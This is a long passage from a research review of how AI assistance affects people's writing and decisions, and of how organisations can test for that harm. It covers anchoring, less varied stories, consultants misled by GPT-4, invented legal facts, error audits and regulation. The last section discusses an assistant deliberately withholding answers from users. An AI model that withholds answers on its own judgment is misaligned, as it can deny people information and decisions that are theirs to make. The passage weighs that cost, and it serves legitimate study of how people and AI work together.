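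Suppose a person and an AI each write a ten-paragraph report. The better version of each paragraph earns 8 points and the weaker one 5. The AI wrote the better version of six paragraphs and the person of the other four, so the AI's report scores 68 and the person's 62. A writer who combines them by picking one version of each paragraph scores 74 on average if they pick the better version 80% of the time, but 65 if they pick at random, which is less than the AI's report scores alone.

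So combining drafts takes the same skill as using advice on a decision. In this example, the writer has to recognise the better paragraph more than 60% of the time to beat the AI. That may be easier than judging a diagnosis, because a reader can often see that a paragraph is dull or confusing, while a radiologist can't see directly whether a spot is cancer. A writer who likes neither version can also write a third. But these advantages shrink when the text's value depends mostly on one claim, such as which investment a report recommends.

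### Writing the draft or commenting on it

In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) tested two ways of using a language model to help people write advertisements. The model either did most of the writing, as a "ghostwriter", or commented on what the person had written, as a "sounding board". Experts and non-experts wrote ads with and without this help, and the researchers ran the ads on social media and counted clicks.

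Comments improved the non-experts' ads and brought their wording closer to the experts'. Ghostwriting had no significant benefit, and it made the experts' ads worse than those they wrote without AI, even though people and AI are supposed to work well together on this kind of task.

Chen and Chan attribute the loss to anchoring, in which the first version people see influences what they do next. People given a finished slogan tend to adjust it, whereas they might have considered several if they had started with a blank page. This could hurt experts most because their own first idea would often have been better than the one they were given.

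People may also change a draft less if it reads smoothly. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked people with relevant expertise to edit scientific abstracts. When the editors didn't know who had written an abstract, they made fewer changes to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, often because the AI's seemed more readable. This is weak evidence of anchoring, because the AI's abstracts may have needed less work. Writing first doesn't always help, either. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did no better when they answered before consulting the AI.

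### Good writing with a wrong recommendation

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports the best-known experiment on open-ended office work. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks the AI does well and tasks it does badly. They call it jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

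About half of the consultants did 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, all about a new shoe. The tasks included suggesting products, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher.

The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but the right answer also depended on details in interviews with company staff. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, those with AI 70%, and those with AI and training 60%.

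If the AI's own answer was always wrong, there were no cases where only the AI was right, and the formula from the four-cell table reduces to T = (1 − h)H. The fall from 84.5% to 70% then means that about 17% of the consultants who would have been right gave up the right answer. With training, about 29% did.

Graders also rated how well the consultants argued for their recommendations, and consultants who had used AI scored higher even when their recommendation was wrong. A manager who judged the reports by clarity and persuasiveness would therefore have preferred the group that made more mistakes.

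The researchers chose a case that would mislead the model, so the experiment shows that AI can do this kind of harm but not how often it does. A later experiment at the same firm had a better result, even though ChatGPT could not solve its tasks alone either. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data science problems outside their training. Those with ChatGPT outscored those without it by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction.

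One likely reason for the difference is that few of these consultants would have been right without the model, whereas most of those working on the business case would have been. The model could also help with parts of the data science problems without being able to finish them. The gains may not apply to all the consultants, since only 487 of the 986 submitted work. After a few hours of practice with ChatGPT, the consultants who had used it were worse than the others at guessing which problems it could solve.

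### Better stories that are more alike

Even when AI improves each person's work, it can make the group's work less varied. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote without AI, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

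Access to five AI-generated ideas raised ratings of the stories' novelty by 8.1% and of their usefulness by 9.0%. Usefulness meant how well a story suited young readers and could become a publishable book. The writers who scored lowest on a test of creativity gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. Writers did not rate their own stories any higher with AI help, so they misjudged its effect, as the developers in METR's first trial did, although they missed a benefit rather than a loss.

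To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser had a program turn each story into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity:

similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b).

Similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. On a scale multiplied by 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.9 points higher with one AI idea and 0.7 points higher with up to five. The stories written without AI spanned only about 8 points on this scale, so the shift was around a tenth of that range. Writers with access to AI ideas also stayed closer to those ideas, which is another sign of anchoring.

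An invented example shows why this could matter. A magazine asks ten writers for a story each and needs one that is outstanding. If each writer has an independent 10% chance of producing one, the magazine has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of getting at least one. Now suppose AI raises each writer's chance to 15% but leaves the group with only three different ideas, and stories with the same idea succeed or fail together. The magazine's chance falls to 1 − 0.85³ = 39%, even though each writer's chance has risen. The stories in the experiment converged much less than in this example, so any real loss would have been smaller.

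The loss of variety seems to depend on what the AI contributes. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), writers who took ideas for metaphors from AI produced a less varied collection. Those who used AI only to refine and explain their own metaphors produced about as much variety as writers without AI.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined this division of work more closely, using stories that each went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. People did every step for some stories, and GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, did every step for others. Readers rated the AI's stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35 for the people's, but the AI's stories were far more alike. Their diversity, measured as 1 minus the average similarity, was 0.19, compared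 with 0.53 for the people's stories.

In the remaining stories, people did one kind of step and the AI did the rest. Diversity in the final versions was highest, at 0.40, when people made the revisions, compared with 0.36 when they wrote the plan, 0.28 when they wrote the draft and 0.21 when they only reviewed. It was highest with human revision because people cut and changed parts of the plot, while the AI mostly reworded the existing text. The stories people revised also had the lowest average creativity rating, 4.54, but the differences in creativity between the mixed groups were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that people sometimes discard the good parts of a draft. None of the mixed groups was clearly more creative than the AI alone.

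### Experiments with newer models

The experiments by Chen and Chan, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and Doshi and Hauser all used models from 2023 or earlier. The most direct later test of factual accuracy comes from law. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, by Schwarcz and other researchers, then tested two newer tools. One was o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, which searches legal sources and bases its answers on them.

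Michigan Law (2025) describes a study in which 127 students each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The tasks included writing a client email and a legal memo. Lawyers graded the work without knowing which tool the student had used, and both tools significantly improved its quality. But AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that o1-preview also introduced made-up information, while work done with Vincent contained about as much of it as work done without AI.

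The students with o1-preview therefore had a milder form of the consultants' problem. Their analysis was deeper, but their facts were less reliable. An invented court case can harm a client more than deeper analysis helps, so an overall grade may hide the more important change. The result for Vincent suggests that access to sources can prevent much of this invention. Both tools are now old, and the newest models may invent less.

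AI can also change what a text claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models, including GPT-5-mini, 86 student essays on self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments. The models changed the meaning much more than the students had when revising the same essays, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the first claim, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

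Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among people who let the AI write much of the text. But participants chose how much to use it, and people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to leave the writing to the AI.

AI feedback on people's own drafts looks safer, although its benefits are small. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large university course, students revised their work after getting either ordinary feedback from teaching staff or feedback prepared with an AI tool. The AI-supported feedback led to revisions that scored 5% higher, roughly the gain from meeting two more marking criteria, but the students did not learn more.

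*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that drafts improved by an average of 0.3 points on a 5-point scale after AI feedback, with no significant difference between feedback from a flattering AI and from an objective one. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 24 students wrote essays with no AI, limited AI or unlimited AI. The pilot found no detectable difference in essay quality, but it was too small to rule one out. Essays written with unlimited access were closer to the AI's own writing. Of the students with unlimited access, 25% would have submitted the essay as independent work, compared with 62.5% of those with limited access.

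Newer tools have improved legal analysis more than GPT-4 did, but good writing can still hide a mistake. There is less evidence on whether the newest models still make writers' work more alike, since even the 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues used an old model.

### Who rates the work, and against what

When a task has no single right answer, how well a team scores depends heavily on who rates its work. In Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), 2,310 people made advertisements, each paired with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Human raters thought the human-AI teams produced better text but worse images than the human-only teams. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, also rated the human-AI teams' text higher but rated the images equally good. When the ads ran online, with about 5 million views, the two kinds of team did about equally well overall.

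AI raters may also judge work by different criteria than human raters do. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of research papers at a major AI conference, 21% of which an earlier analysis had identified as AI-generated. The reviews identified as AI-generated gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. If organisations use AI to grade work that people wrote with AI, they may record an improvement that human readers would not see.

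The baseline matters just as much. Ju and Aral compared pairs of one person and an AI with pairs of people, so an equal result meant that the AI had replaced a worker without making the ads less effective. Their experiment doesn't show whether the person added anything to what the AI could do alone. A study of visual ads summarised by NYU Stern also tested AI alone. Ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, while using AI to modify the experts' ads brought no significant improvement. The combination did no clear harm compared with the experts alone, but it probably did worse than the AI alone. Telling viewers that an ad was made by AI reduced clicks by 31.5%.

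In the later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI helped people more when the AI alone was better than they were. So a large improvement in someone's writing may mostly reflect how well the AI writes, and is not by itself evidence of good collaboration.

Even with agreed ratings and baselines, people can want different things from the same work. Li and colleagues put creativity and diversity on a common scale and calculated

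value = u × diversity + (1 − u) × creativity,

where u is the weight on diversity. Among the stories that people and AI made together, the best role for people was reviewing when u was below about 0.2, planning when it was between 0.2 and 0.5, and revising when it was higher. An advertiser who needs one good story and an editor who needs thirty different ones should therefore divide the work differently.

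## How to detect that AI help is doing harm

A hospital, firm or AI developer that wants to test its AI should first decide what counts as a good result, because the best way to divide work between people and AI depends on the goal. It might choose accuracy, time, or a score that penalises a missed tumour more than a false alarm. It should choose before seeing any data, because some measures will improve by chance if it tries enough of them. Asking users whether the AI helps is not enough, since the developers in METR's study felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

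The test should also score the decision people make at work. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people judged whether defendants would be re-arrested. People with AI help gave more accurate probabilities than people working alone, but the two groups' yes-or-no answers were about equally accurate. A court that tested only the probabilities would expect a benefit that might not appear in its decisions.

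### The three conditions to compare

A complete study measures the person alone, the AI alone and the assisted team on the same kind of cases.

A study that doesn't test people working alone can't show whether they would do better with the AI switched off, which was the gap in the mammography experiment with planted errors. If the AI isn't tested alone, a study can miss a loss like that of the trainees in Singapore, who did worse with the AI than the better of the two would have done alone. Developers often measure accuracy without testing people and the AI together. If doctors score 85% alone and an AI scores 90%, doctors using the AI might score 80% or 95%, depending on what they do with its advice.

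Testing the AI alone usually costs the least, because it needs no participants. The tester should run the same version that people will use, on the same cases. With a chatbot, it helps to run the model twice, once on the complete case and once on what users typed. The difference in accuracy shows how much people lose by describing the case badly.

### Assigning the help at random

If people choose when to use the AI, they may use it on harder or easier cases than the rest, which would make the comparison unfair. Evaluators should instead assign AI use at random, commonly in one of three ways.

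Assigning by person gives some people the AI for the whole study and others no AI. This comes closest to everyday use, because people have time to form habits. But people differ in skill, so a small study may by chance put the better ones in one group. If people with the AI might pass its advice to colleagues without it, it is safer to assign whole clinics or teams.

Assigning by case gives each person the AI on a random half of their cases, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. But help on one case may affect the next. A radiologist who has just seen the AI catch a faint fracture may look harder for fractures on the next scan without AI, which would make the AI's benefit look smaller. People may also keep cases out of the study, as METR found when developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

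In a within-person study with a wash-out period, each person judges the same cases with and without AI, several weeks apart. This removes differences in skill and case difficulty, but it takes twice as many judgements and works only with recorded cases. The order should be random, because if everyone works without AI first, any improvement from practice will look like a benefit of the AI.

Before buying a system, when it has only recorded scans, a hospital could run a within-person study, which compares the same clinicians with and without AI help. Once the system is in use, the hospital could provide AI help on some cases and not others, and compare the results.

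### Splitting the results by whether the AI was right

Average accuracy can hide serious harm. In the data of Shi and colleagues, for example, the average hardly moved while accuracy fell sharply on the questions the AI got wrong. The two invented teams from the four-cell example, which both scored 72% with an AI that was wrong in 20% of cases, show how to split the results:

| | Accuracy where the AI is wrong | Accuracy where the AI is right | Overall |
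|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| Team A | 20% | 85% | 72% |
| Team B | 40% | 80% | 72% |

These figures give the two fractions in the formula for T:

h = 1 − (assisted accuracy ÷ unaided accuracy), where the AI is wrong

r = (assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) ÷ (100% − unaided accuracy), where the AI is right.

For team A, h is 1 − 20/50 = 60% and r is 10/25 = 40%. For team B, both are 20%.

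Like the formula, the calculation assumes that the team keeps any answer on which both partners agree. A tester can avoid this assumption by having people answer before they see the advice and then counting how many answers they change. But people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it, so the results may not apply to a system that shows its advice from the start.

The tester should also look at different groups of patients or customers separately. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a team can do better overall than either partner alone while doing worse for some groups. They also recommend weighing any gain against the time, training and mental effort it requires, since a tiny gain may not justify constant checking.

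### How many judgements a study needs

Small losses are hard to detect. Suppose people are right 80% of the time alone and 77% with AI help. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900 judgements.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A study with 300 judgements per condition could reliably detect only a fall of about 10 points, so a result of "no significant difference" does not rule out a loss that matters.

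The formula treats every judgement as independent, but judgements by the same person resemble each other. When a study assigns AI by person, the required number of judgements must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are. With 50 judgements per person and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and each condition needs about 10,000 judgements from 200 people. Assigning AI by case avoids most of this increase, because each person's judgements with AI are compared with their own judgements without it.

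Estimating h can take even more data, since it depends only on cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. If these make up 10% of cases, 2,900 judgements include about 290 of them, enough to estimate an h of 40% to within about 6 percentage points. If they make up 2%, the margin is about 13 points. A study of recorded cases can include extra AI errors and then weight the results to reflect how often such errors normally occur. It shouldn't include too many, because people who see an AI fail constantly may stop trusting it.

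### What a perfectly rational user would score

The oracle is an unrealistic target because nobody knows in advance which partner is right. Guo and colleagues propose a fairer target, based on decision theory. They imagine a rational user who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and knows how often each partner is right in similar cases. This user always picks the answer more likely to be right.

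Suppose the example above consists of 1,000 yes-or-no cases based on images. The person and the AI disagree on 300, and the AI is right in 200 of these. In 140 of the disagreements the image is clear, and the AI is right every time. In the other 160 the image is blurred, and the person is right in 100. A rational user would follow the AI on clear images and the person on blurred ones, and get 240 of the disagreements right. Adding the 600 cases that both got right gives a score of 84%. The AI alone would score 80%, so a rational user could gain at most 4 points over it. The oracle would score 90%.

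Both teams score 72%, which is 12 points below the rational user. To explain the shortfall, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real people did, but in the most suitable cases:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which people follow the AI | 140 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Best possible score at that rate | 84% | 76% |
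| Actual score | 72% | 72% |
| Loss from following the AI too much or too little overall | 0 points | 8 points |
| Loss from not telling good advice from bad | 12 points | 4 points |

Team A follows the AI as often as the rational user would, but in the wrong cases. Its members need to learn that the AI does badly on blurred images. Telling them to trust it more, or less, would not solve the problem. Team B would gain most from following the AI more often, especially on clear images.

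Guo and colleagues call the two parts reliance loss and discrimination loss. When they applied the method to the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. The teams had outperformed either people or the AI alone, yet they achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

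The method can also show that an experiment has no chance of success. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational user would have gained little by combining their judgement with the AI's. A firm can make this calculation from the separate answers of its staff and its AI before it pays for a study of the assisted team.

Real cases rarely fall into two neat types, which makes the rational user's score hard to estimate. If every case is unique, a computer can find chance patterns in the records that seem to predict who is right. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit that includes these patterns, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and testing the result on cases they had set aside. Their main results use the upper limit, which exaggerates how much people could have gained, but the lower limit supports the same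 conclusions.

### Finding the people whom the AI harms

An AI that helps on average may still harm some of its users, but they are hard to distinguish from users who were just unlucky. Suppose someone with 80% accuracy judges 50 cases with AI and 50 without, and the AI makes no difference to their accuracy. The gap between the two scores has a standard error of 8 percentage points. About one such person in six would therefore score at least 8 points lower with the AI by chance.

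Statisticians deal with this by shrinking each person's result towards the group average:

adjusted effect = (V × own result + E × group average) ÷ (V + E).

Here V is the variance of the true effects between people, and E is the square of the standard error of the person's own result. The tester estimates V by subtracting the average E from the variance of the observed results. Suppose the AI raises accuracy by 2 points on average, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, so V is 4. One radiologist's accuracy seems to fall by 6 points with the AI, with a standard error of 4, so E is 16. The adjusted effect is (4 × −6 + 16 × 2) ÷ 20 = +0.4 points, which is no reason to take the AI away. If the radiologist had read 16 times as many cases with the same result, the standard error would be 1 and the adjusted effect would be −4.4 points, which would be a reason for concern.

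Researchers used this method to reanalyse readings by 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray project of Agarwal and colleagues, this time for 15 findings. They measured how far each radiologist's probabilities were from those of the specialists, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. The average effect of AI help was close to zero, which hid that it reduced the error by up to 1.4 points for some radiologists and increased it by up to 1.3 for others.

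Experience, specialising in chest radiology, earlier use of AI tools and accuracy without AI all failed to predict who would benefit. Experienced radiologists did resist wrong advice better in the mammography experiment, but the total effect of AI also includes the right advice that people take up, and less experienced readers may gain more from that. The size of the AI's error was a better predictor. When its probability was within 20 points of the specialists', its help reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, its help increased their error by 17 points, though this happened in only 371 readings.

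The reanalysis also showed that a hospital can misjudge who benefits from AI if it uses the same readings to measure both a radiologist's skill and the AI's effect. Someone who has a bad run without AI will probably do better next time, with or without help, so the weakest radiologists will seem to gain the most. In the X-ray data, this mistake produced an apparent extra gain of 0.36 points for every point of unaided error. The link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured skill on some cases and the AI's effect on others. So a hospital that wants to know which radiologists the AI helps has to test them individually, on enough cases.

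### Checking after deployment

A good test result can go out of date when the developer updates the AI, the mix of cases changes, or people grow used to the system. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers know little about how long complementarity lasts, so testing should continue after people start using the AI.

The most direct method is to keep a small random share of cases unassisted. If that share is 5%, detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% takes about 1,500 unassisted cases and 28,000 assisted ones. People have to know when the AI is off, or a radiologist may assume the AI has cleared a scan that it never checked.

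Another method is to insert cases with known answers, including some where the AI is wrong. This lets evaluators measure h without waiting for outcomes, but the planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In medicine, the test cases have to stay out of real patients' records, and staff should know that such tests take place.

Organisations can also audit error overlap, meaning how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose an audit for hospitals that plan to use a language model:

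1. Record the clinician's diagnosis and plan before showing the model's answer.
2. Run a fixed version of the model on the same information.
3. Score both against a standard chosen in advance.
4. Sort the cases into the four cells, both overall and for each kind of case.

Amoei and colleagues suggest measuring how often the clinician and the model are wrong on the same case, and rejecting the model if this overlap exceeds a limit set in advance, such as 1.2 times the chance level. They suggest a stricter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the two sets of errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. The overlap in the example is about twice that.

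That limit is hard to apply. Even if the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would confirm that the overlap was below the limit only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases would do so 60% of the time. The limit may also reject useful models. In the example, the clinician scores 90.5% and the model 92.5%, but the oracle would score 98.5%, so there is a lot to gain despite the overlap. Some overlap is normal because some cases are hard for everyone. The audit is better suited to showing how much a team could gain. Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating it while clinicians use the model, to measure how much of that gain they achieve.

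Regular audits can also reveal what Amoei and colleagues call complementarity drift, in which a model complements its human users less well even if its own accuracy improves. Suppose an update raises an AI's accuracy from 90% to 92%, but the share of cases that both the AI and the human get wrong grows from 2% to 5%. The team's highest possible accuracy then falls from 98% to 95%. Amoei and colleagues recommend a new audit after every major update, and want named people to have the power to pause the tool. Their proposal is still untested, and they know of no published audit of this kind from a hospital using its own cases.

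If clinicians record their own answer before seeing each piece of AI advice, the hospital continually collects data on h and r. But clinicians who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer, so leaving a share of cases unassisted is still useful for checking how well they do alone.

### When the truth comes late or never

All of these methods depend on knowing the right answer, which can take years to find out in cancer screening. The records may also leave out some cancers, since doctors usually order a biopsy only if someone suspects cancer. Cancers that the radiologist and the AI both miss then look like correct all-clear results.

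A hospital can reduce this problem by having independent experts examine a random sample of all cases, including those that both the doctor and the AI called normal. Suppose both call 9,000 scans normal, and experts find 3 missed cancers in a random 300 of them. The best estimate is 90 missed cancers among the 9,000, but the true number could plausibly be between about 30 and 260. The experts shouldn't see the AI's answers, because those answers could sway them and make the AI appear more accurate than it is.

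Simpler signs, such as how often people override the AI, are available sooner. A sudden change in that rate is a reason to investigate. High agreement may mean that the people and the AI are both right, or that people have stopped noticing the AI's mistakes, so it doesn't prove that the team is doing well.

### The objection to withholding help

Before a proper test, nobody knows whether an AI helps, and patients without it still get ordinary care. This is the usual reply to the objection that leaving it off for some patients seems wrong when doctors believe it saves lives. Withholding useful help from a few patients can also cause far fewer errors than failing to notice that the AI harms the rest. Suppose a hospital handles 30,000 cases a year and keeps 5% of them unassisted. If AI help raises accuracy by 3 points, withholding it causes about 45 extra errors a year. If it lowers accuracy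 by 3 points and nobody finds out, the other 28,500 cases include about 855 extra errors every year.

This reply becomes weaker once there is good evidence that the AI prevents serious harm. The hospital can stop withholding the AI in those cases and compare two versions of it instead, or have people answer first and then show them the advice before their decision takes effect. Every patient still benefits from the advice, but the hospital can no longer accurately measure how well people do without it. If the hospital leaves any share of cases unassisted, it should first get an ethics board's approval and set a rule for ending the practice early.

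### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the law calls automation bias. The article sets no measure of how well people perform with the AI, so a company could warn its users about automation bias without checking whether they still accept wrong answers. Even physicians with 20 hours of AI training reasoned less accurately when the advice contained serious errors.

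Technical standards could add such a measure, but most do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management. Partly because of such delays, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

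The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which advice software is exempt from medical device regulation. Software that analyses medical images is not exempt. Other software can be if, among other conditions, professionals can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. The FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, because it recognises that urgency makes automation bias worse. But it says only that developers "may need" to test usability in some cases. Developers therefore often don't have to show that professionals can judge the advice for themselves, even though the exemption depends on it.

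In a January 2025 draft, the FDA asks developers of AI devices that do need review to describe how the device fits into clinical work and how much it automates. It lists performance figures for the device's label, including sensitivity and specificity, with results for different groups of patients. Henry and Forton (2026), writing for a regulatory consultancy, explain that the draft also covers usability for the "Human-AI Team". But a doctor can find a system easy to use and still make worse decisions with it.

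The rules may change soon. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI and monitor them after approval. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. Regulators could close much of the gap by requiring developers to publish results for the person alone, the AI alone and the assisted team, split by whether the AI was right.

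## Whether an assistant can know when to hold back, and what holding back costs

A hospital can measure afterwards how often AI advice made its staff less accurate, but an assistant deciding whether to hold back has to predict the harm in each case before anyone knows the right answer. To do that, it needs to estimate how likely its own answer is to be wrong and how well this person would do alone.

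### Recognising its own errors

Confidence figures can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for deciding when to hold back. Suppose three assistants answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 800 right:

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 1,000 | 800 |
| B | 98% on 750 and 26% on 250 | 735 and 65 |
| C | 99% on 750 and 90% on 250 | 735 and 65 |

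Assistant A gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so it is calibrated. But it has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong, so it can only hold back on every question or on none. Assistant B is calibrated and also discriminates well. By holding back on the 250 questions where its confidence is low, it removes 185 of its 200 wrong answers and loses only 65 of its 800 right ones.

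Assistant C is badly calibrated, since it reports 90% confidence in answers that are right only 26% of the time. It could still hold back as successfully as B by staying silent whenever its confidence is below 95%. A developer could also use records of past answers to correct C's confidence levels, but no correction would help A.

Real models fall between A and B. B is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time, counting ties as half. In the data of Shi and colleagues, the figure for Sonnet was about 73%. An assistant with that score might flag 120 of its 200 wrong answers and 112 of its 800 right ones. Holding back the flagged answers would then remove almost one right answer for every wrong one.

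Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of whether models decline to answer when they lack the knowledge. It asks for facts from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. One of its measures is the hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In its November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's current *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) results include a rate of 4% for each of two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage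 wrong, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, or roughly 57% of those it didn't get right.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model recognises its own errors, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined, but not how many right answers it withholds by being too cautious. Recalling facts is also different from reading a scan or judging a legal argument, so a model could do well on this test and still be a poor judge of when its medical advice is wrong.

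Developers' own figures are hard to compare with these. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% later the same afternoon. It also changed the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it made the fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance.

### Estimating how the person would do alone

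People may give clues to their ability in conversation by mentioning their profession, using technical terms correctly, sharing their own attempt or saying how sure they are. But the kind of help they ask for can be misleading. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested people on fractions before giving some of them an AI assistant. Those who later asked it for answers had not done significantly worse on this test than those who asked for hints or did not use it. An assistant that treated requests for answers as a sign of low ability would have misjudged many of them.

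An assistant could estimate a person's accuracy by asking for their answers first, but it seldom receives the correct answers, so it would have to compare the person's answers with its own. The person in the earlier example is right 90% of the time alone and loses 5.25 points of accuracy with advice from an assistant that is right 75% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, the two would agree 70% of the time, so the assistant would estimate the person's accuracy at 70%. From that mistaken estimate, it would predict a gain of 4.25 points and show its advice.

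A hospital can avoid this mistake by checking both the doctors' and the AI's readings against later diagnoses, but that measures how doctors do on average, not how a tired doctor will do on the next scan. A chatbot also can't observe what someone would do if it didn't answer. They might ask a colleague, search the web, guess or give up, and the harm of holding back depends on which they do.

### Four costs, and what can be said in reply

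Users may misread an assistant's silence. The assistant might hold back because its answer is unreliable, which suggests a hard case, or because the person would do well alone, which suggests an easy one. Users who don't know which rule it follows may relax when they should be careful.

People can also be misled when an assistant's rule for holding back changes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a fracture, and software marks 80 of those 100 with no false alarms. The 920 unmarked X-rays contain 20 fractures, or 2.2%. If the developer then has the software withhold the 40 marks it is least sure of, there are 60 fractures among 960 unmarked X-rays, or 6.3%. A doctor who still assumes the old rate underestimates the risk of a fracture in an unmarked X-ray almost threefold.

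When an assistant holds back, it should give its reason, such as "no reliable answer" or "not checked". This is much better than unexplained silence, but the reason is also a kind of advice. A doctor who learns that the AI found a case difficult may order a test that the patient doesn't need.

People who get used to intermittent warnings may also look less carefully when none appears. Constant help can reduce attention too. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when software marked possible growths. The model in *When not to help* predicts that silence on easy cases would preserve people's attention for hard ones, but this needs testing with real users.

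A third objection is that adults have a right to see information and judge it for themselves, especially since the withheld answer may be correct. An assistant can respect this right by saying that it is holding back an answer and showing it on request, but the people most easily swayed by bad advice may be the first to ask. The objection is weaker when the decision affects someone else. A hospital that already decides which scans need a second reader can reasonably decide when its radiologists see AI advice, but a company has less justification for hiding an answer from someone making a decision about their own savings.

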